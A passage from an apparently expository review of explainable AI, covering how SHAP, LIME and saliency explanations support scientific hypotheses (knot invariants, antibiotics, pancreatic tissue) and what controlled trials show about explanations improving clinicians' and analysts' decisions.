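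Oh and Jin set a condition even for how-possibly claims. A description of a model is a serious candidate for explaining a phenomenon only if it fits what researchers already know, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure they understand, or can be tested against the phenomenon. A description that meets none of these criteria is only about the model.

### Customers, hotels and SHAP values

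Many business researchers skip this condition. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. In about 42.5% of them, the researchers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals. The mistake is easy to make, because dropping one word turns "higher values of this feature raise the predicted outcome" into "higher values of this feature raise the outcome".

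Wang and colleagues then measured how often the second sentence is true when the first is. Since nobody knows the true relations in real customer data, they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, how strongly the features correlated, and the number of curved relations and interactions. For each dataset, they searched several families of models for the most accurate one and compared its explanation with the function that generated the data.

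One comparison was about direction. They changed feature j by some amount δ and checked whether the attribution and the true outcome moved the same way:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big[e_j(x_{j,\delta})-e_j(x)\big]=\mathrm{sign}\big[G(x_{j,\delta})-G(x)\big]$$

Here x is the original case, x with the subscripts j and δ is the altered case, e is the attribution for feature j, and G is the true function. For LIME, the left-hand side is its coefficient multiplied by a small δ. The test makes an allowance for changes that barely affect the true outcome. The score is the share of comparisons that match, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

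The other comparison, of strength, ranked the features by average importance, once for the model and once for the true function. They then computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means identical rankings. With five features, a score of 0.5 could mean that the first and third had swapped places, and the fourth and fifth had too.

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But scores were much lower on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's score for strength fell to about 0.5, and so did LIME's score for direction, which is close to guessing. A researcher with one real dataset would not know whether it was one of those with low scores.

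These averages are surprisingly good, given that Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP close to random guessing at predicting the effect of small changes. But Wang and colleagues computed SHAP values before and after each change and looked at the difference, so they had already run the model on the altered input. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to infer the effect of a change from the attribution at the original input, as a reader of a single explanation would.

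The simulations were also easier than real research in two ways. First, G depended only on features that the model could see, plus random noise. Real customer data usually omit some causes, and a feature that is correlated with a missing cause can have a high attribution even if it has no effect itself. Second, Wang and colleagues defined the true importance of each feature by applying the same method, SHAP or LIME, to G. They therefore tested whether the explanation of the model matched the explanation of G, but did not test whether either one measures importance in a sense that a manager would care about.

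A five-percentage-point increase in a model's accuracy was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's score for direction. But accuracy was not enough, because models with similar accuracy can rely on different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the features by their SHAP values. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Of the data's properties, correlation between features caused the most trouble, presumably because a model can use one correlated feature in place of another without losing accuracy.

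Disagreement between models' SHAP or LIME rankings may be a warning sign that researchers can check without knowing the truth. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the rankings were across the ten models, and this agreement correlated with the score for strength at 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' outputs barely correlated with that score, at 0.09 and 0.02. Agreement between rankings was a weaker guide to direction, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

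The check compares several models under one explanation method, whereas the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed compared several methods on one model. Disagreement between models is a good reason to distrust a ranking, but agreement is less informative outside a simulation, because ten models trained on the same confounded records may all rely on the same confounder. Averaging the ten models' SHAP values improved the scores for direction somewhat, but scores on some datasets were still poor. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to form hypotheses about data, then test them with other methods.

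### A relation between two descriptions of a knot

Mathematics offers an unusually clear example of such a test. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if one can be bent into the other without being cut. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends. Geometric invariants measure the shape of the space around the knot. An algebraic invariant called the signature describes certain surfaces whose edge is the knot. In Live Science's *DeepMind cracks 'knot' conjecture that bedeviled mathematicians for decades*, Alex Davies of DeepMind says that nobody had previously proved a connection between the two kinds of invariant.

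In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to look for a relationship between two descriptions of knots. *Explainable Deep Learning and Guiding Human Intuition with AI* (2022) sets out the general method. Researchers take many objects z, each with two descriptions, X(z) and Y(z), and train a model to predict Y(z) from X(z). If the model predicts far better than chance on new objects, the two descriptions are probably related.

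The network predicted the signature from the geometric invariants well enough to suggest a real relation. Davies and colleagues then averaged the size of the gradient for each invariant over many knots. Three invariants stood out, all of which describe the geometry close to the knot. They retrained the network on these three alone, and it did almost as well. The mathematicians on the team combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature. They thought the difference between the slope and twice the signature could be no larger than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume (the volume of the space around it) plus a constant.

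Several large collections of knots supported this conjecture, but it was false. Davies and colleagues constructed knots of a special form that broke it. They then brought in another invariant, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop, and proved that

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

for every hyperbolic knot K (the large class of knots that have these geometric invariants). Here σ is the signature and c is a constant.

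The proof doesn't rely on the network or its gradients, so it would be valid even if the gradients had been misleading. The gradients were useful because they narrowed a long list of invariants to three worth studying, though ordinary statistics might have done that too. The false conjecture is at least as instructive as the theorem, because it held for several sets of knots besides the one that suggested it, and the mathematicians found an exception only when they built knots to challenge it.

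### Pieces of molecules that kill bacteria

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory. They measured whether each one stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether it harmed human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million more compounds.

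Wong and colleagues took the compounds that the networks rated as effective and safe, and used a search to trim each one to a small piece that still scored high for antibiotic activity. They called this piece a rationale. If several promising compounds had the same rationale, they might belong to a new class of antibiotics.

This is a testable hypothesis about chemistry. Wong and colleagues obtained and tested 283 compounds, and active compounds were more common in the classes that the rationales had suggested. One class worked against strains of *S. aureus* that resist methicillin, an older antibiotic, and reduced the number of bacteria in mice with infected skin or thighs.

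The laboratory results show that the rationale is a good guide to which molecules kill these bacteria, but not how the molecules kill them. Wong and colleagues investigated the mechanism in separate experiments, which suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrical and chemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the networks could not have revealed this, because their training data contained nothing about membranes.

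### Fat cells and diabetes

A recent study of type 2 diabetes stopped at an earlier stage. For *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) collected tissue from 100 living pancreatic surgery patients, 35 of whom had diabetes. Pathologists can't reliably tell from such tissue who has the disease. The researchers stained the samples to bring out different kinds of cell, photographed them under a microscope, and trained networks on 75 of the patients to identify who had diabetes. The best combination of networks reached an AUC of 0.956 on the other 25.

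That combination used stains for nerve fibres and for two kinds of hormone-producing cell, but no stain for insulin, although the failure of insulin-producing cells is central to the disease. A set of stains that included insulin did worse. Oh, who used an earlier version of the study as the main example of explanation leading to scientific knowledge, thinks this challenges the usual focus on insulin-producing cells. Klein and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the stain for nerve fibres also faintly marks other cells, including those that make insulin, so the networks may have had indirect information about them.

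Klein and colleagues made heatmaps of the tissue to find which structures the networks weighted heavily. These included fat cells, connective tissue and the islets, which are small clusters of cells that release insulin and other hormones. They then measured the structures directly and used regression to test whether the measurements were related to diabetes, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and other differences between the groups. People with diabetes tended to have more connective tissue, larger clusters of fat cells, and islets that were closer to fat cells. Klein and colleagues suggest that substances released by the fat cells might damage the islets.

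The regression improves on reading the heatmaps because it concerns the tissue rather than the network. But it used the same 100 donors whose heatmaps had suggested what to measure, and Klein and colleagues report no new group of donors and no experiment. The regression also treats the six images from each donor as separate observations, 600 in all. It adjusts for differences between stains and between the two hospitals, but apparently not for images coming from the same donor, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values imply. For the distance between islets and fat cells, the reported coefficient is −0.633 with a standard error of 0.237. If a donor's six images provided no more information than one, the standard error would be about 0.58, and the result would not be significant.

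A second analysis, of images made with fluorescent stains, gave only one set of measurements per donor. It found no significant relation between any of the tissue measurements and diabetes, although the number and size of the islets were related to insulin secretion. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference partly to lower sensitivity. The heatmaps were also inconsistent. The networks gave more weight to fat cells in people without diabetes in one kind of image, and in people with diabetes in the other.

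Earlier studies had also found more connective tissue in the pancreas of people with diabetes, which is the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin require. The suggestion about fat cells is plausible too, and other work links fat in the pancreas to the disease, but the suggestion is still a how-possibly claim. Klein and colleagues describe their results as a foundation for future research, which seems fairer than Oh's description of the regression as validation.

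### Why the test needs new data

A hypothesis that came from a dataset will usually fit that dataset, whether or not it is true. Suppose researchers could make 100 measurements of the donors' tissue, none of them related to diabetes. About five would differ between the groups by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A network trained on these donors might well rely on those five, and a perfectly faithful explanation would list them. If the researchers tested the five on the same donors, all five would pass, because they were chosen for differing by chance in these donors. In a new group of donors, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none would.

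Testing the network on held-out donors doesn't remove this problem. A high AUC is good evidence that the network has learned something that holds beyond the training data. But the network may rely on ten features, of which four are real and six are accidents, and the AUC doesn't show which are which. Researchers need to state each hypothesis first and then test it on people whose data didn't help suggest it. With 100 donors, they could take their hypotheses from the heatmaps of 75 and run the regression on the remaining 25. This would make the test less sensitive, which is a serious drawback when tissue from living people is so hard to get.

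Repeating the study with new donors from the same hospitals would only help rule out a chance result. Everyone in the study had had pancreatic surgery, so any effect of their illnesses on the tissue could reappear in the next 100 patients from those hospitals. Donors from elsewhere might reveal such an effect, as new hospitals revealed the faults in the X-ray models, unless it is present wherever surgeons remove pancreatic tissue. Even if islets were closer to fat cells in every group of people with diabetes, the fat cells might be a consequence of the disease. To find out whether fat cells harm islets, researchers would have to change the distance between them and observe the effect, for instance by growing islets in the laboratory with and without fat cells beside them.

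## Do explanations improve the decisions of people who receive AI advice?

Researchers who suspect that fat cells harm the islets can wait for tissue from new donors, but a doctor who receives AI advice about a patient usually has to accept or reject it within minutes. Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors choose well. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

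To test this hope, researchers need to compare people who receive advice with an explanation to people who receive the same advice alone. Comparing them to people who get no help can be very misleading. Suppose people classify 70% of cases correctly by themselves, 78% with AI advice, and 79% with advice and an explanation. The advice and explanation together raise accuracy by nine percentage points, but the explanation adds only one of them.

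### What the pooled experiments show

Haag made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. It covers 27 articles reporting 33 studies in which people made decisions that researchers could score as right or wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
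| Advice with explanation, against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice with explanation, against advice alone, in studies at low risk of bias | – | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

The gains are standardised mean differences. Experiments differ in how hard their tasks are and how much people's scores vary, so Haag divided the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

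$$g=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}}-\bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

Here each x̄ is a group's average share of correct decisions and s is the standard deviation. Haag's version also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If s is 12 percentage points, a gain of 0.52 is about six points and a gain of 0.09 is about one point, or half a case on a test of 50. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means that an average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of the people with advice alone, compared with 50% if the explanation had no effect.

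The estimated gain of 0.09 is statistically significant but may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were unclear methods of assigning people to groups and the exclusion of participants after the experiment began. The average gain over advice alone was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

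The result for the best studies makes a large average benefit very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. Its interval extends to 0.14, which would be about 1.7 percentage points in the example above.

The small average seems to reflect small effects in most experiments, rather than large gains and losses that cancel out. Sampling error accounts for about half of the variation among the 68 results in the comparison with advice alone. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average hardly changed, and sampling error accounted for about 85% of the remaining variation. Haag stresses that the effect depends on the setting, but these figures suggest that explanations made little difference in most settings researchers have tried.

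The type of explanation didn't make a clear difference either. The gain over advice alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals (Haag grouped anchors with these). Only the gain for attributions was significant, but the intervals for the other two are so wide that either could easily be as good.

Results varied across the articles Haag summarizes. Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold. Participants who saw similar meals as an explanation did better than those who received only advice, and they were better at noticing the AI system's errors. Carton and colleagues asked people to identify toxic online comments. AI advice made participants slightly less accurate than they were without help, and highlighting the toxic passages led them to miss more toxic comments. In a lending experiment by Goyal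 and colleagues, explanations generally improved people's decisions but also brought them closer to the model's biases.

Chen and colleagues asked people whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its price. LIME explanations significantly improved people's answers compared with no support, but SHAP explanations did not. Chen and colleagues suspect that people found LIME easier to learn to use. Another possible reason is that the question was about the effect of changing a feature, which LIME sometimes predicted much better than SHAP in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues.

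Haag's estimates cover only classification accuracy, so explanations may still save time or help people learn for later cases. Haag also excluded experiments in which participants had to predict the model's output instead of the right answer. Explanations may well be more useful for that task, because they describe the model.

### A gain among dermatologists

Some individual trials have found larger benefits. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations would help specialists tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified photographs, half of them of melanomas, with an AI system's diagnosis beside each one. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same photographs again, but this time the system also named the visual signs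 behind its diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms and outlined them on the picture.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% (95% interval 77.0 to 82.6) to 82.7% (80.3 to 85.0), a statistically significant difference. With eight photographs of each kind, one extra correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points to a dermatologist's score, so the average gain was a little under half a correct diagnosis. Scores rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

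The explanations always came second. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, which makes it less likely that the participants remembered the photographs. But the participants had already practised the task and worked with an AI assistant. If half of them had started with the explanations, the researchers could have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. Because of this problem, Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions.

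Other results also suggest caution. An earlier experiment by Chanda and colleagues found higher accuracy with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the newer experiment, the gain was clear among the 51 dermatologists who took part online. Among the 25 who took part in a more controlled setting, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which could be due to chance.

The gain may also have come partly from the dermatologists following the AI system more often. In the 753 diagnoses for which Chanda and colleagues analysed eye movements, they agreed with the system 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. When a system is usually right, people can improve their scores by agreeing with it more, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

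The explainable classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the full set of test images from which the researchers chose the photographs. The dermatologists' average was lower even with explanations, so they might have done better by accepting every output. However, the classifier's accuracy was only 76.9% on images from a clinic that had contributed none of the training data. A dermatologist who always followed it there would probably have done worse than these dermatologists did. An explanation would be most useful if it helped dermatologists tell when to rely on the system.

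The experiment ran from December 2023 to June 2024, with an image classifier built to distinguish just two diagnoses.

### When the advice is wrong

A much larger trial, led by University of Michigan computer scientist Sarah Jabbour and published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, deliberately included misleading advice. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 American states, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. For some patients, they also received an AI model's assessment of the three causes. A random half of the participants saw heatmaps of the chest X-ray regions the model had used most.

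Without AI advice, the participants' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice with heatmaps raised it by 4.4, so the heatmaps added about 1.5 points. With only about 230 people per group, each judging a handful of patients, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

For other patients, the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. On these figures, unexplained advice would lower accuracy overall if it were biased in more than about one case in five.

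The University of Michigan reports that the heatmaps did not help the participants recover from the fall in accuracy, even though an explanation should be most useful in a case like this. The heatmaps for the model that relied on age highlighted signs such as low bone density instead of the lungs, and the participants knew enough medicine to see that these signs were irrelevant to pneumonia.

Even if a heatmap made the participants doubt the advice, it didn't show what was causing the patient's breathing trouble. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw saliency maps did rate a defective dog-breed classifier lower, but they were deciding whether to recommend the classifier, not what breed a particular dog was.

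*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar result from psychiatry, where explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor advice about medication. It also cites a study in which 50 general practitioners received incorrect AI advice about a skin problem and only 10% disagreed with it.

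### Fraud analysts who did best without advice

Poor advice can harm decisions even if nobody has biased the model. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three professional analysts who review online payments for fraud. A variant of a random forest, already in commercial use, scored the payments. The payments were from November 2019, and all had scores near the threshold for refusal because the model's owners send only uncertain cases to people.

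The analysts first reviewed 200 payments using only the transaction data. They then reviewed another 200 with the model's score as well. In the last stage they also saw the six features that contributed most to the score. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method designed for models built from decision trees, each calculated these contributions for 300 payments.

| Information | Accuracy | Share of frauds caught | Share of legitimate payments refused | Average time |
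|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |

Half of the payments were fraudulent, so the analysts could have been right about 50% of the time by guessing. With the score alone, they were barely more accurate than chance. Adding explanations appeared to raise their accuracy by between five and nine percentage points, though none of these gains was statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation.

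Comparing explained advice with unexplained advice isolates the effect of the explanation, but it can't show whether people should receive the advice at all. An experiment needs a third group without AI support to answer that. A company might still prefer the faster decisions. Analysts with a score and an explanation took 9 to 16 seconds less per payment, depending on the method, than those who had only the data.

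Three analysts are too few to represent a profession, and the stages always came in the same order, so tiredness or growing experience could have affected the results. The drop from 62% to 51% was significant only at the lenient 10% level that Jesus and colleagues had chosen. It was also measured on payments that the model scored near the middle of the scale, where a score carries little information. Scores nearer either end might have helped the analysts.

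### Correct and faulty explanations of insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions about doses instead of diagnoses. Eight hospital clinicians recommended insulin doses for 40 cases, first on their own, then with a neural network's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and an explanation. A panel of three specialists provided the reference doses. The neural network had been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022.

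| Support | Average difference from the panel's dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Dose accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount from the first row to the last, but neither step was significant by itself. Clinicians' confidence rose significantly when they saw the recommended dose, even without an explanation. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the four clinicians with one to three years of experience, and the more experienced clinicians' accuracy changed little. As in the melanoma experiment, everyone saw the same cases in each round, at least a week apart, and the explanations always came last. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from considering a patient for a third time.

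The explanations were also unusual. He and colleagues started with a relative of the Shapley value that gives separate numbers to pairs of features, so an interaction does not have to be split between the two features. They then had specialists review the results and added penalties to the calculation for explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge. In one case, a clinician had halved a patient's pre-lunch insulin dose from 6 units to 3, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for less insulin, which He and colleagues considered wrong. After they added a penalty, the explanation counted it as a reason for more.

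But the penalties changed the explanation without changing the network's recommendation. If the network did treat the combination as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation was faithful and the new one hid a fault. Making explanations agree with medical opinion makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. This might do no harm while the recommended doses are good, but when a dose is bad, the clinician may see a sensible explanation that has little to do with why the network recommended it.

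He and colleagues also tested deliberately faulty explanations. For ten cases, they shuffled the features and their contributions so that the explanations made no medical sense, without telling the clinicians. The clinicians still received the network's recommended doses. The researchers scored the benefit of the explanations by combining the accuracy of the clinicians' doses with the clinicians' confidence. The benefit shrank with the faulty explanations and sometimes became negative, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

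Faulty explanations had a different effect from sensible ones, which suggests that the clinicians paid attention to what the explanations contained. However, Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on non-medical problems in which people moved further towards the AI system's answer when it came with an explanation, and good and poor explanations had the same effect. The insulin result is the weaker evidence because it comes from eight people and ten cases, and because the score includes confidence. A clinician who recommends the same dose but feels less sure of it will get a lower score, although the patient's treatment hasn't changed.

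### Influence, confidence and usefulness

People can find an explanation useful without making better decisions, and they can dismiss it and still follow the advice. Nagendran and colleagues investigated this with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure in 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's recommendation, or the recommendation with a list of the features that most influenced it.

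Experts disagree about the right doses for sepsis, so the researchers measured how far the information shifted the doctors' prescriptions instead of how accurate the prescriptions were. The AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one. For the other drug, the average shift was the same with and without an explanation. The doctors were therefore willing to change their prescriptions in response to the AI system, but an explanation didn't affect how willing they were.

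Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 2.2 among doctors in training and 2.0 among senior doctors. These ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor had followed the explained recommendations, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that asking experts' opinions is a valid way to evaluate explanations. Some doctors said the features in the explanations didn't seem medically plausible.

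The AI system in this experiment had learned from the records of 17,083 patients in a database covering 2001 to 2012. It did not show how certain its recommendations were, which might have affected how the doctors used them.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and finds the same gap between opinions and decisions. Feature attributions tend to improve what clinicians think of an AI system, but their effect on decisions is less clear. In several studies, both opinions and objective measures improved when explanations used examples or named concepts. The melanoma experiment fits this pattern, because its explanations named concepts that dermatologists already use.

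This is more encouraging than Haag's result for explanation types, but weaker evidence for a difference between them. The review doesn't pool the results into a single estimate, and many of its studies had no comparison group. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as being at high risk of bias. The insulin and fraud experiments would both get that rating, although neither was about medical images.

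### Whether newer systems would change the result

None of the five AI systems in these trials was a language model, and all were at least two years old by October 2026. Newer systems may well give better advice, which should increase the gain from the advice but leave fewer errors for explanations to prevent. If a system is right in 80% of cases, someone who always follows its advice makes 20 errors in 100 cases, and explanations could prevent at most those 20. If the system is right in 98% of cases, explanations could prevent at most two.

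A language model can also explain its advice in fluent text and answer questions about it. The trials with heatmaps and feature lists can't show whether that would help people more, because a persuasive paragraph may affect a reader differently from a highlighted area on a lung scan.

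## Why is the benefit of explanations to decision-makers so small?

A doctor who receives a saliency map with an AI system's output usually already has the scan. Software computes the map from that scan and the model, so it can't contain anything about the patient that the scan doesn't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses this fact to prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from such an explanation. Real people aren't ideal reasoners, but the proof helps identify where any benefit to them would have to come from.

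### An ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues describe a decision by what might be true (the patient is ill or healthy), what the person can do (order a biopsy or not) and a score for each combination. They then imagine a reasoner who receives some information V and knows exactly how often each state of the world accompanies each value of V. She always chooses the action with the highest expected score, and her average score is

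$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

Here a is an action, s is the true state and u is the score. Nobody who has only V can do better on average. The proposition is that

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

where X is the input, Ŷ is the model's output and Z is an explanation computed from the two.

For example, at the second hospital described earlier, Model B outputs "ill" whenever a scan has the scanner's mark, although the mark is unrelated to illness. Suppose 200 patients arrive, half of them ill. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if she is healthy, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way.

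| Scan | Ill | Healthy | Output of model B | Explanation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung signs, mark | 45 | 5 | Ill | Mark present | Biopsy |
| Lung signs, no mark | 45 | 5 | Healthy | Mark absent | Biopsy |
| No lung signs, mark | 5 | 45 | Ill | Mark present | No biopsy |
| No lung signs, no mark | 5 | 45 | Healthy | Mark absent | No biopsy |

An ideal doctor knows the numbers in this table. She orders a biopsy whenever she sees lung signs, because 90% of those patients are ill. She earns 90 points on these 100 patients and 50 on the other 100, an average of 0.70 per patient. Each row has only one output and one explanation, so seeing them doesn't help her work out which patients in that row are ill, and her choices and score stay the same.

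The general proof works the same way. Two patients with the same input and output get the same explanation, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. If the explanation varies at random, as LIME's can, the variation doesn't help either, because it is unrelated to the patient.

### Three measures of an explanation's value

Even if an explanation can't add information, it can help someone make better use of the information she has. Guo and colleagues propose three measures of how much her use of that information could improve and how much of that improvement an explanation achieves.

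The theoretic value is the best possible score with the input minus the best possible score without it. In the example, a doctor who knew nothing about individual patients would average 0.50 whether she ordered a biopsy for everyone or for no one, so the theoretic value is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. This value is the same for every explanation method because it depends only on the decision and the data. If it is close to zero, no explanation is likely to help much.

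The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's own decisions don't already capture. Suppose a real doctor, without explanations, follows model B for half her patients and the lung signs for the other half. She averages 0.60, which leaves 0.10 to gain.

The behavioural value is the difference an explanation makes when people receive it, which researchers have to measure in an experiment. If explanations that point to the mark persuade this doctor to follow model B for only a quarter of her patients, she averages 0.65, and the behavioural value is 0.05. The explanation helps by making her look at the lungs again, but it is useless for diagnosis by itself, since half of the patients with the mark and half of those without it are ill.

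Guo and colleagues estimated these values for a biopsy decision, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score possible without looking at individual patients. LIME, SHAP and examples of similar patients each had a much lower value by themselves, although the examples had a higher value than LIME or SHAP. Most of the possible benefit therefore depended on whether the explanations could help people read the X-rays and records better.

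They also reanalysed two older experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people's own judgements already contained. Their effect on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points, and even explanations written by experts made no difference.

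Guo and colleagues note that their method would have predicted the second result. This is plausible, but they did the calculation after the experiment, and two experiments are too few to show how often the method predicts correctly. Still, the calculation suggests one simple reason for small gains. Most people can tell whether a review is positive without help, so there is little for an explanation to improve.

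### Where real people fall short

The proof can't be the whole reason explanations help so little, because it also applies to the advice. The model computes its advice from the input too, so an ideal reasoner who has the input needs neither the advice nor the explanation. Yet Haag's pooled results showed that people with explained advice do considerably better than people without support, and most of that gain comes from the advice. People evidently can't extract everything from a scan or a patient's records, and they benefit when a model extracts some of it for them.

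Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner whom an explanation could help. The first gets only a blurred version of the information in the input, perhaps because a long record takes too much effort to read. An explanation helps her if it is easier to use than the record. The second has the right beliefs but sometimes makes the wrong choice, such as when she is short of time. An explanation may help her judge whether the output is correct, for example by letting her compare the features it highlights with the ones she would have used.

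A third kind of reasoner knows nothing about how inputs or outputs relate to the truth. She can't benefit from either kind of help, because she has no basis for judging an explanation. She would need to be told directly how likely the output is to be right. So people seem to need some expertise to benefit from explanations, but those with a lot of expertise may have less to gain. The insulin experiment roughly fits this pattern, since most of the improvement came from clinicians with one to three years of experience, though there were only four of them.

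The proof also assumes that the person has seen the whole input. If a doctor overlooked an abnormal blood test, an explanation that mentions it can help, but so could displaying the patient's abnormal results without explaining the model.

People can learn something from similar cases that they can't learn from a list of features. If the software shows a doctor five similar patients and what happened to each, she learns a little about how inputs relate to outcomes, which the ideal reasoner already knows. This may be why similar patients were more useful than LIME or SHAP in the biopsy data.

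### When the question is about the model

In the proof, the model is fixed and only the patient's condition is unknown. For a researcher, the model is often the unknown, and then the proposition doesn't apply. Suppose she has a scan with both lung signs and the mark, and wants to know whether she is running model A or model B. Both output "ill", so the input and output don't help her. A faithful saliency map would show which model it is, because the map depends on a computation she doesn't already know.

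Guo and colleagues provide some evidence for this contrast. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell which model had produced a given text, and the explanations described the patterns most active inside the network. Three such descriptions contained nearly all the information needed for the best possible score, leaving a gap of about 4% of the theoretic value. In the biopsy data, the explanations contained only a small share of the information needed.

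Even so, that information was hard to use. When another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human auditors, its accuracy rose by only two percentage points with three descriptions and four points with five. Human auditors might do better or worse.

This difference in the question seems to explain much of why explanations help more in research than in decision support. A doctor can also learn from an explanation that the model relies on the mark, but she still has to work out whether the patient is ill, and the scan is a better guide to that. Her discovery also helps fewer people. If a developer finds out that model B relies on the mark, the hospital can replace it and every later patient benefits, whereas a doctor who finds this out during an appointment can improve only one diagnosis.

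The rest of the gap comes from time and opportunity, since a researcher can test a doubtful explanation and a doctor usually can't.

### Why some evaluations looked better

The same distinction explains why some early evaluations were misleading. Many researchers tested explanations with a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one. Typically, they gave participants the input and the explanation and asked them to predict the AI system's output, which the explanation could reveal. In real use, people can already see the output but don't know the correct answer.

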